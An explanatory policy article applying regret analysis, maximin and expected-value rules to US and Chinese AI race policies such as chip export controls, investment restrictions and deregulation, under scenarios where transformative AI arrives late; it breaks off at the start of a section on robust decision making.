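# Regret analysis of AI race policies if transformative AI arrives late

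## The policies, the bet behind them, and what regret means

AI race policies are measures a government takes to reach advanced artificial intelligence before a rival does, or to stop the rival from catching up. The United States and China adopt most of them, largely with each other in mind. The value of such a policy depends heavily on when transformative AI arrives, which nobody knows. A government that expects AI to upend the economy or the balance of military power within three years can reasonably make sacrifices that would look reckless if the upheaval were twenty years off. Regret analysis is a way of choosing a policy without knowing the date. For each policy in each possible future, the analyst measures how far the result falls short of the best the government could have achieved in that future.

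Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy or the military balance on the scale of the industrial revolution. A model that proves hard theorems does not qualify until offices, factories and armies work differently as a result. Forecasters more often give dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The report distinguishes that capability from its deployment and from the transformation of society, which may come on a different timetable. Late arrival means that transformative AI comes only after 2035, however capable AI has become by then.

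### Three families of policy

Chip controls are export rules that limit the sale or remote use of advanced AI chips. They aim to leave a rival with less compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. AI chips perform enormous numbers of calculations at once, and only a few companies can make them, as ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) explains. A government with influence over those companies can therefore limit a rival's supply. A US Commerce Department rule of November 2026, for example, places restrictions on supplying third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) describes the target as China's remote access to compute,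 since a Chinese firm that cannot buy a chip may still be able to rent one abroad.

Equipment controls, a closely related policy, limit the sale of the machines and parts used to make advanced chips, so they affect what the rival can produce for itself in later years.

Investment restrictions bar or screen investment in a rival's AI and chip firms, or the rival's investment at home. Limits on outbound investment can withhold investors' contacts, advice and customers as well as their money, while limits on inbound investment can stop a rival from acquiring technology by buying the firm that owns it. The US Treasury's outbound investment rule, in force since January 2025, prohibits some American investments in Chinese chip, quantum and AI companies and requires investors to report others.

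Deregulatory industrial policy is public support meant to speed up AI building in the home country, through lighter rules, faster permits, public land, credit or tax relief. For instance, President Trump's July 2025 order on data centre permits directed federal agencies to speed up environmental reviews and open federal land to large projects.

Governments tend to use these policies together. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, pairs export controls, which limit China's supply of compute, with industrial policy at home and partnerships abroad, which strengthen the US side. It reports that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 AI chips and that training one leading model could take millions by 2030. China also combines policies. When Washington agreed to sell it some better chips, Beijing approved part of the imports on conditions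 that protect its drive for self-sufficiency, the ability to make the AI chips it needs without foreign chips or equipment.

### The bet they share

Dario Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, makes one of the clearest arguments for accepting large sacrifices now. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything will take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars to build, and will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. American companies will have the chips, he says, but China can't make comparable ones any time soon. It would have to import or smuggle them, and millions of chips are much harder to smuggle than the tens of thousands that the Chinese company DeepSeek was reported to hold. If China can't get them, the United States and its allies will have the most powerful AI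 to themselves, at least for a while. Because AI can eventually help build better AI, that temporary lead might become durable.

Most of those steps depend on the date. If transformative AI arrives in 2040, Chinese chipmakers will have had fifteen years to improve, and the models that the controls kept out of China in 2027 will be long obsolete. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics that takes no side on the policy, compares early and late arrival. If transformative AI is two to three years away, denying China chips limits how much AI it can run when it matters. If it is ten or more years away, China will probably have built its own chip industry, and the controls may mainly cost firms like Nvidia revenue and speed up China's move to chip independence.

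A control causes lost sales every year it is in force, but the head start it provides wears off. If annual losses stay the same, a control that lasts fifteen years costs far more in total than one that lasts three, and the country that imposed it may have no head start left when the decisive years begin.

The same reasoning applies to the other policy families. *Deregulation* here means accepting more risk from AI, or more damage from building it, in exchange for speed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of that exchange, grants that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of AI superiority brought decisive strategic benefits. Without such benefits, the country gives up its protections for a temporary lead. Investment restrictions likewise matter most if the rival has no time to find the money elsewhere. ICLE quotes Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, as saying that money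 was never the company's problem but chip bans were. This suggests that limits on capital constrain AI developers less than limits on chips even in the short run, though one well-funded firm is weak evidence about an industry.

A policymaker can accept only part of the bet. According to ICLE, the technology analyst Ben Thompson would drop the controls on finished chips and tighten those on chipmaking equipment, because he thinks China will struggle to go much further without the most advanced machines. That combination makes sense for someone who expects a long contest and wants to slow the growth of China's chip industry without giving it a captive market.

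A country can lead in AI by having the best models or by leading in diffusion, the spread of AI through its economy, its armed forces and other countries. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a May 2026 issue of the ChinAI newsletter, that national power comes mainly from diffusion and that diffusion is slow. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and did so chiefly through communications, transport and logistics. China has cloud computing giants, yet its businesses adopt cloud services at half the American rate. If AI has little effect on national power for a decade or more, Ding reasons, the benefits of chip controls shrink and their drawbacks grow.

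One weakness in this argument is that diffusion needs chips too. Dylan Patel, a chip industry analyst whom ICLE quotes, says that training a model accomplishes almost nothing by itself, and that the economic and military gains come from running it at scale, which takes a great deal of compute. A country short of chips may therefore fall behind in both developing AI and using it. The online essay *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* first argued that chip policy comes too late if AI is near and matters less than using AI well if it is far. After an exchange with readers, its author added that chip export controls, at least, probably would matter. How much they matter in the long run depends on whether China can make enough chips of its own, which depends as much on its factories as on AI.

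### Regret, worked on a small example

In this example, a government can either ban the sale of AI chips to a rival or promote free sale. The payoffs are invented, and they measure how much better or worse off each policy leaves the country than having neither policy, which scores 0. The ban has a payoff of +8 if transformative AI comes early, because the rival is short of chips in the decisive years, and −4 if it comes late, because exporters lose customers and the rival learns to make its own chips. Free sale scores 0 if AI comes early, because the extra revenue and the rival's gains cancel out, and +2 if it comes late.

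Regret is the payoff of the best available option in a scenario minus the payoff of the option chosen. For an option *a* in a scenario *s*:

regret(*a*, *s*) = highest payoff any option gets in *s* − payoff of *a* in *s*

If AI comes early, the ban is the best option, at +8, so its regret is 8 − 8 = 0 and free sale's is 8 − 0 = 8. If AI comes late, free sale is the best option, at +2, so its regret is 2 − 2 = 0 and the ban's is 2 − (−4) = 6.

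| Option (invented numbers) | Payoff if early | Payoff if late | Regret if early | Regret if late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on chip sales | +8 | −4 | 0 | 6 |
| Free sale | 0 | +2 | 8 | 0 |

Regrets are never negative, and in every scenario at least one option has a regret of 0. Adding the same amount to every option's payoff in a scenario doesn't change the regrets. For example, if both payoffs in the early scenario rose by 10, the regrets there would still be 0 and 8. Two analysts can therefore disagree about how good an early-AI world would be and still agree on the regrets, as long as they agree on how much difference the policy makes in that world. Comparing the 6 with the 8 is harder, because that requires one scale for both worlds. Even with such a scale, a government needs a decision rule, and some rules also require estimates of how likely each scenario is.

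Regret differs from loss. In the late scenario the ban loses 4, but its regret is 6 because the country also misses the 2 it could have gained from free sale. Free sale never loses anything in this example, yet it has the largest regret in the table, the 8 that the country forgoes if AI comes early. A policy can also lose without regret. If free sale had yielded −5 in the late scenario, the ban's −4 would have been the best available result, and its regret would have been zero.

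Regret depends only on the payoffs, so it differs from blame, which depends on what a person knew and how well they reasoned. An analyst works out regrets beforehand for every scenario, including the ones that never happen. On these numbers, a minister who banned chip sales on the best advice available and then saw AI come late would have a regret of 6, but might deserve no criticism. A careless gamble that happened to be the best choice for the scenario that occurred would have a regret of 0.

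Sarma and colleagues observe that the harm from preparing too little is vivid and easy to attribute, while the harm from preparing too much is diffuse and slow to appear; nobody can count the innovations that people never pursued. An official who mostly fears blame will therefore lean towards the policies that suit early arrival. A regret table counts the 6 in full, even if no voter would notice it.

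### Why the late case deserves study now

Many forecasters now expect AGI within a few years, and recent experience supports them. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem of the Millennium Prize class. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

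Scepticism about AI progress has also dated badly. The Brookings commentary *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) defended looser chip controls partly because AI progress seemed to have hit a wall. The year's results refuted that premise. The conditional in the title is still worth examining, because the cost of shutting American suppliers out of a huge market does not depend on whether the author judged progress correctly.

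Forecasters have also erred by expecting powerful AI much too early. In 1965, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. The same year, the mathematician I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist before 2000. Both forecasts appear in the *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026), a hobby catalogue that includes only failed and still-open forecasts, so it can't be used to estimate how often forecasts fail. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) made a more careful check in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, which reviews their own widely read scenario of rapid progress. Measurable progress had been fast, but only about 65% of the pace they predicted, a figure that a July update raised to about 75%.

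AI can also become very capable long before it transforms the economy, because an economy can take a long time to reorganise around a new technology. Todd and most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now.

Policies outlast the forecasts that justified them. According to the historian Chris Miller, whom Brookings cites, the American chip controls of 2022 were based on a judgement that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. Four years later the US government is still adding to them. Amodei's essay put the decisive moment in 2026 or 2027. In May 2026 Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028 and, as ChinAI points out, again recommended keeping advanced chips from Chinese labs, even though the date had moved. The slip is small, about a year, and Todd found company leaders only slightly too optimistic.

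Governments sometimes reverse course. The Trump administration repealed one chip rule in May 2025, four months after its predecessor issued it, and in December 2025 announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. ABC News traces that easing to a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping two months earlier, so it owed more to diplomacy than to any new view of AI timelines. Repeal also does not undo all of a policy's effects. ICLE warns that once Chinese manufacturers can make state-of-the-art chips, it may be impossible to restore their country's dependence on Taiwan's factories. If a government lifts its chip controls in 2032, its chipmakers will be selling to customers who have had ten years to find other suppliers.

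## Deciding what counts as late and setting the scenarios

A regret table has one column for each possible future, and the columns are useful only if someone in 2034 could tell which future they were in. This requires a test for whether transformative AI has arrived, based on things people can observe.

### A test for arrival

Tests of capability are the easiest to write. One of the strictest comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's spring round. The panel defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system could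 pass this test before most offices had started using it, so a pass wouldn't show how much AI had changed.

The philosopher Toby Ord instead judges whether AI is transformative by its effects. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he looks for civilisation-scale changes, such as AI doubling the global rate of technological progress or making half of all people permanently unemployable. His examples suggest a workable test with an economic part and a military part, of which AI needs to pass only one. AI passes the economic part if it adds about two percentage points to annual growth in output per person, in the United States or China, for three years running. That would roughly double the recent American rate. Growth rose by less than that in the industrial revolution, but the rise lasted for generations. AI passes the military part if it is the main reason that the country with the best systems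 could defeat or disarm a rival of similar size and budget. No statistical office publishes data on this, so the military part depends on the judgement of defence staffs, who may disagree or keep their answer secret.

People who argue about AI timelines often have different events in mind. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes the date when AI takes over AI research, the date when the physical world feels the impact, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. If AI took over AI research in 2027 but growth surged only in 2037, arrival would be late on the two-part test, unless the research lead had already produced a decisive military lead. Someone who thinks the research lead settles everything would set the deadline at 2027 and rate chip controls higher than they score in the late columns.

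### Forecasts as they stood in late 2026

Most published forecasts give a date for when AI will reach a particular capability, and that capability differs between forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) gives the updated view of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Three days later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explained in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) why he had changed his mind. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait and defended that view on Patel's podcast in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). The table also includes earlier forecasts from the expert panel, Ord and Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from hundreds of people.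 The Metaculus forecast comes from 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

| Forecaster | When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that a company would choose over the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
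| Ege Erdil, on Patel's podcast | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Metaculus, via 80,000 Hours | February 2026 | AGI, on a four-part definition | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI, on the 90th-percentile definition | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Toby Ord, Forethought | 2026 | AI that could take over if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |

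Only Ord's row comes close to meeting the two-part test. A capability normally has to exist before it can change an economy, so the other dates are better read as the earliest plausible arrival times than as estimates of arrival.

The largest influence on Lifland and colleagues was a report from METR, an independent evaluation organisation. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI itself. Lifland and colleagues put the part due to AI at a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. Patel also cites METR, alongside figures from Anthropic and OpenAI, but AI's rapid progress in mathematics was an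 important part of why he changed his mind.

Erdil accepts that AI is speeding up research but doubts that the speedup can keep compounding for long. The main disagreement is over what he calls a software-only singularity, in which AI researchers keep finding ways to get more out of a fixed stock of chips and data, each improvement makes the next one easier, and ten years of progress happen in six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives it more than 50%. If Erdil is right, further progress has to wait for more chips and more real-world data, which take longer to obtain than software improvements.

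The expert panel's dates are much later, partly because its forecasts are older, from April and May. Its median expert expected the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a model at 3.1 hours. An earlier round also underestimated progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, which happened in 2026.

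The panel's answers about AI's impact are more useful for estimating when a transformation might happen. The panel used Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which puts electricity at level 8 (a technology of the century), agriculture at level 9 (a technology of the millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, the experts gave AI a 35% chance of being at level 8 in 2040, a 24% chance of level 9 and an 11% chance of level 10. They therefore saw a 30% chance that AI would still not be transformative by 2040 if that requires a change as large as electricity, and a 65% chance if it requires one as large as agriculture. Both figures would probably be lower today, but they are far from zero.

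### Why the input should be a wide distribution

Ord argues that nobody should plan around a single date, early or late, because well-informed people disagree and each forecaster is also unsure. Planning around a narrow range of dates gives almost no weight to the chance that those who disagree are right. In the expert panel, Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the total variation came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty.

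Even people known for predicting early dates give some probability to later ones. Ord analyses a forecast Kokotajlo made earlier in 2026 for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its most likely year was 2028, but it gave only 27% to arrival by then and 24% to dates after January 2037, when the second presidential term after the current one ends. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast earlier. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence strong enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down, which leaves a two-in-three chance of a longer wait.

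Forecasters who expected slow progress have done worst lately, which is a good reason to shift the distribution earlier. It is a weaker reason to cut off the late end, because most of the misses concerned what AI can do, not how soon it changes the economy. The early forecasts are also unstable. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his date for AI that can replace a leading company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change and somewhat more confidence. Later evidence could push the date back again.

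Ord warns officials against two ways of misusing a wide range of dates. One is to pick whichever date suits them because experts call it credible, like a mayor who hears of a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to clear, which will probably happen only when the event is already under way. A regret analysis therefore keeps a column for every credible scenario, and the decision rule determines how much each column counts.

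### How capable AI could still transform the world late

AI can be capable even if transformative AI arrives late. As Patel recounts, an AI system solved a Millennium Prize Problem in 88 hours, and by August Claude models were leading more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work by the company's own measure, up from under 1% in February. Models also often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day. Older scenarios of slow progress don't fit these results well. One of the five scenarios in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* (2025) has progress levelling off by late 2026 because good training data runs out, but progress did not level off that year. A believable late scenario has to explain why economic output and armies keep changing at an ordinary pace when such systems are on sale, and the explanation affects the value of each policy.

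The inputs to AI progress may run short. Todd argued in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* that growth in computing power and research staff would continue until at least 2028, and now reports that the drivers of progress have held up so far. After 2028 the costs become very large. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and the chip analyst Dylan Patel expect more than $10 trillion of total AI investment by the end of the decade, and discuss whether the borrowing behind it could set off a sovereign debt crisis.

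The effect of each policy depends on which input runs short. If chips are scarce, withholding them from a rival matters more, at least until the rival can make its own. A shortage of electricity favours faster permits and public land for power plants and data centres, and the case for these measures doesn't depend on hurting anyone else. If money runs short, governments that lent to data centre builders take losses, while limits on investment in a rival's firms start to have an effect because other investors no longer replace the missing ones.

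The Centre for Future Generations scenario in which progress levels off also assumes that complex businesses take years to adopt AI, because they need customised systems, security reviews and trained staff. That assumption has held up better than the assumption of a data shortage. If slow adoption causes the delay, training, procurement and clear liability rules would help more than a rule that speeds up data centre construction, because a lack of data centres isn't the constraint. Chip controls also achieve less if Chinese firms would have been slow to use the chips anyway, while American suppliers still lose the sales.

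Some tasks may resist automation even when models excel at others. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still thinks today's systems could not simply take over white-collar work, because they lack basic learning abilities, which limits their productivity. Erdil expects AI to beat any game on the Steam store and fold laundry at roughly human speed within a year, but his median for full automation remains 2040. In this kind of late arrival, AI might transform code-breaking, cyberattack and mathematics long before it runs a hospital. Denying chips to a rival could then bring a real security gain in the 2020s, even without the economic gains that would justify a crash building programme.

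Governments or companies could also slow AI down on purpose. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial slowdown in their forecast, but in the same post they urge one, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, so their dates wouldn't hold if people followed that advice. If the United States and China both slowed down, control over chips might help each side check that the other was keeping to the deal, whereas lighter safety rules would undermine it. Pursuing a joint slowdown may also conflict with the race policies. Patel says that Erdil and Kokotajlo agree the United States should stop antagonising China if it thinks it will need a global treaty. If only one country slowed down, part of this would reverse, because chip controls would give that country more time.

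Two analysts can therefore agree on 2040 and disagree about nearly every payoff.

### Eight worlds

Jake Sullivan, US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, a law student who previously built AI systems for the US government, sort these possibilities into eight worlds in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign Affairs, January 2026). They ask three questions, each with two possible answers. Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, or will it be "bounded and jagged", meaning that it hits limits for a time and is uneven across tasks? Will breakthroughs be hard or easy to copy? Is China racing to the frontier, or is it spreading existing technology and planning to imitate later?

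| World | AI progress | Copying | China racing? | What the contest looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Yes | An arms race, with export controls as tight as Washington can enforce |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | No | American dominance, and the problem of using it well |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Yes | Powerful AI spreads everywhere; defences matter more than containment |
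| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | No | A short American lead |
| 5 | Bounded and jagged | Hard | Yes | A long innovation race |
| 6 | Bounded and jagged | Hard | No | A comfortable American lead |
| 7 | Bounded and jagged | Easy | Yes | A race to spread systems abroad |
| 8 | Bounded and jagged | Easy | No | A contest over adoption, as with 5G networks |

World five most resembles a slower version of today's rivalry. Sullivan and Feldman would keep research spending high without treating it as an emergency, and would support robotics and advanced manufacturing for the long term. They warn that investors may panic too early or keep spending too long. Export controls still help slow China, but Washington has to take care that they don't hinder sales of American systems to other countries.

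In world six, the United States has time. China puts its effort into applications and cheap versions of American products, and Washington can concentrate on safety and on sharing the gains at home. It would welcome partners but keep the critical parts of the technology in the country, and it would not aim to spread American systems as fast as possible.

In world seven, an advance stays exclusive only briefly. Private investors hold back because imitators would take the profits, and secrecy brings little return. The better strategy may be to publish or widely license safe versions of important systems and to help finance data centres abroad. Export controls do less good in this world and in extreme cases could harm the American effort. World eight resembles the history of many ordinary technologies. Open-source models dominate, and investment follows expected sales.

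The usefulness of chip controls depends on why copying is easy as much as on whether it is. Sullivan and Feldman discuss this for world three, but the same reasoning applies to the late worlds. If China has its own advanced chips, controls on American ones become essentially useless. If Chinese firms catch up through theft, or through distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers, chip controls still delay them somewhat, because running the copied model takes compute.

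Experts are split on the copying question. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* surveyed 362 members and contacts of the Council on Foreign Relations in spring 2026. Of these, 46% expected only two or three actors to be able to build frontier AI by 2035, while 54% expected the ability to spread to dozens. Only 10% placed themselves near the middle of the scale. The survey is an imperfect guide to whether China can catch up, because the respondents were mostly North American and often specialists in foreign policy, and because two or three frontier actors might include a Chinese one. Still, the split is a good reason to work out both cases separately instead of averaging them.

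### The four scenarios

Eight columns are too many when most of the payoffs are rough estimates. Four are enough to bring out the effect of timing:

- **Early:** transformative AI arrives before 2030.
- **Middle:** it arrives from 2030 to 2035.
- **Late and hard to copy:** it arrives after 2035, or never, and rivals take years to match a breakthrough.
- **Late and easy to copy:** it arrives after 2035, or never, and rivals match a breakthrough within months.

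Worlds five and six correspond loosely to the third scenario, and worlds seven and eight to the fourth. Sullivan and Feldman sort worlds by the kind of AI that emerges and attach no dates. Superintelligence in 2045 would therefore count as late here but still belong in worlds one to four, and bounded AI might pass the economic test by 2033. Worlds one to four mostly fall into the early and middle columns, which don't distinguish between differences in copying. That omission also matters, because Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for an AI researcher that arrives soon.

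A regret table also assumes that the choice of policy doesn't affect which scenario occurs. But policy can affect how hard copying is, because export controls can make it harder for China to catch up, or push China to build the industry that makes it easier. The scenarios therefore describe how hard the technology would be to copy without any new controls, and each policy's payoff includes its effect on China's abilities.

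For the same reason, the scenarios leave out whether China races. Sullivan and Feldman say that Beijing's choice depends partly on how it judges the pace of progress and the difficulty of catching up, and that China would probably start racing overnight if the United States reached superintelligence. Because that choice can change so quickly in response to American moves, it should be counted as an effect of a policy.

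But the simpler table puts worlds five and six in one column, although chip controls accomplish more against a rival that is trying to reach the frontier than against one that isn't, and exporters lose sales either way. That column will overstate the controls' value if China is holding back and understate it if China is racing. The table also hides the main advantage of worlds six and eight, where the United States would have room to slow down and spend more on safety. An analyst who thinks China is mostly content to imitate should expect more regret from emergency spending and loosened safeguards in the late columns than the table will show.

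## Choosing a rule for comparing policies

Each policy has a payoff in every scenario, and a government has to use those payoffs to choose one policy. If one policy does at least as well as another in every scenario and better in at least one, decision theorists agree that the government should drop the worse policy. In the small example, the government can't drop either policy this way, because the ban on chip sales beats free sale if AI comes early and loses to it if AI comes late. When only options like these remain, nobody can prove that one of them is optimal, as the economist Charles Manski points out in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026). The government can only choose by some rule and defend that rule as reasonable.

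To see how the rules differ, suppose the government has a third option, allowing the sale of older chips only. This is a hedge, a choice that gives up some gain in one scenario to limit the loss in another. Its invented payoff is +5 if AI comes early, because the rival still lacks the best chips, and 0 if AI comes late, because exporters keep some customers.

| Option (invented numbers) | Payoff if early | Payoff if late | Worst payoff | Regret if early | Regret if late | Largest regret |
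|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on chip sales | +8 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Free sale | 0 | +2 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Older chips only | +5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

### Maximin, expected value and minimax regret

Maximin comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, who developed it in a 1950 book. Write *v*(*a*, *s*) for the payoff of option *a* in scenario *s*. The government finds the worst payoff of each option and picks the option whose worst payoff is highest:

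choose *a* to maximise [the smallest *v*(*a*, *s*) over all scenarios *s*]

The ban's worst payoff is −4, while free sale and older chips both have a worst payoff of 0, so maximin rejects the ban and leaves the other two tied. The ban's +8 does not affect the result. Manski's *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice* reports that Wald thought maximin reasonable when the decision maker has no probabilities to work with, and quotes the statistician Leonard Savage calling it "ultra-pessimistic".

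Another weakness of maximin, which matters a great deal for AI, is that losses no policy can change may alter its choice. Suppose early arrival is dangerous whatever a government does about chips, so that every early payoff falls by 20. The ban now scores −12, older chips −15 and free sale −20, and the ban becomes the maximin choice, although chip policy makes exactly as much difference as before. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give a real case from British energy planning. If homes switch to hydrogen heating, the country will have to pay for hydrogen infrastructure however many power stations it builds, yet under a worst-case rule that cost could determine how many to build.

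Expected value is the oldest of the rules and dates from the 1700s. The government gives each scenario a probability *p*(*s*), multiplies each payoff by it and adds up the results:

choose *a* to maximise the sum over *s* of *p*(*s*) × *v*(*a*, *s*)

Let *p* be the chance of early arrival, so that 1 − *p* is the chance of late arrival. The expected values are:

- ban: 8*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 12*p* − 4
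- free sale: 0 + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − 2*p*
- older chips only: 5*p*

Older chips have a higher expected value than free sale when 5*p* > 2 − 2*p*, which means *p* is above 2/7, or about 29%. They have a higher expected value than the ban when 5*p* > 12*p* − 4, which means *p* is below 4/7, or about 57%. To maximize expected value, the government should choose free sale when *p* is below 2/7, older chips when it is between 2/7 and 4/7, and the ban when it is above 4/7.

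Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951. The government finds the largest regret of each option and picks the option for which that figure is smallest:

choose *a* to minimise [the largest regret(*a*, *s*) over all scenarios *s*]

The largest regrets are 6 for the ban, 8 for free sale and 3 for older chips, so the government allows the sale of older chips. The government needs no probabilities to make this choice, and the choice would be the same if every early payoff fell by 20.

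Planners use this rule. According to Anderson and Zachary, Britain's National Grid applied it each year, under the name "least worst regret", to help decide which reinforcements of the electricity network to start. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) tests 100 climate policies, each designed for one of 100 versions of a climate-economy model, on all 100 versions. It then selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

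A government that uses minimax regret will often mix two policies if it can. Manski shows, in a medical example, that a planner who uses this rule and is unsure which of two treatments is better gives some patients one and some the other. For chips, the equivalent is a quota. If payoffs change in proportion to the quota, the best mixture is 4/7 of the ban and 3/7 of free sale, with a regret of about 3.4 in either scenario. That is lower than the maximum regret of either policy alone but higher than the older-chips option's 3. A hedge is worth designing only if its maximum regret is lower than the best quota's.

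### Expected regret and the value of knowing the date

Once a government has probabilities, it can average regrets instead of payoffs. The two methods always rank the options in the same order. To see why, write *M*(*s*) for the highest payoff any option gets in scenario *s*. Then:

expected regret of *a* = sum over *s* of *p*(*s*) × [*M*(*s*) − *v*(*a*, *s*)]

= [sum over *s* of *p*(*s*) × *M*(*s*)] − [sum over *s* of *p*(*s*) × *v*(*a*, *s*)]

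= [sum over *s* of *p*(*s*) × *M*(*s*)] − expected value of *a*

The first term doesn't depend on *a*, so it is the same for every option. Each extra point of expected value therefore lowers expected regret by one point, and the option with the highest expected value has the lowest expected regret. At *p* = 0.5, the expected values are 2 for the ban, 1 for free sale and 2.5 for older chips. The corresponding expected regrets are 3, 4 and 2.5, so expected value and expected regret add up to 5 for each option.

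The 5 is what the government could expect if it reliably learned the date before choosing. It would ban sales in the early case and get 8, or allow them in the late case and get 2, for an average of 5. Without that knowledge it can expect at most 2.5. The difference, 2.5, is the value of perfect information, the most that a government should give up to learn which scenario it is in. It equals the smallest expected regret because, as the last line of the proof shows, both are the first term minus the best expected value. Boncompte Pons (2018), in *The expected value of perfect information in unrepeatable decision-making*, credits this result to a 1967 article by Szaniawski.

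If older chips were not an option, the value of perfect information at *p* = 0.5 would be 3, the expected regret of the ban. A good hedge makes a forecast less valuable because it lowers the expected regret of choosing without one. Real forecasts are imperfect, so they are worth less than perfect information.

Boncompte Pons doubts that the formula suits one-time decisions, and gives a textbook example of an oil company with a one-in-four chance of finding oil on its land. Drilling makes $700,000 if there is oil and loses $100,000 if there isn't, and another company offers $90,000 for the land. The value of perfect information is $142,500, which Boncompte Pons calls unacceptable because drilling costs $100,000 and also reveals whether there is oil. But this comparison leaves out the missed sale. A company that drills a dry well loses $100,000 and forgoes $90,000, so its regret is $190,000.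 Multiplying that by the three-in-four chance of a dry well gives $142,500.

The other half of the objection is harder to dismiss. The expected value of drilling is $100,000, but the company will never receive that sum. It is an average over many drillings, and transformative AI will arrive at most once. In a 1954 book, Savage treated probabilities as a person's degrees of belief. He proved that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if maximising an expected value. The proof does not rely on repetition, so an official who accepts those conditions can use expected value for a one-off decision. The official still has to name a probability, and may have little basis for it.

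### Robust decision making

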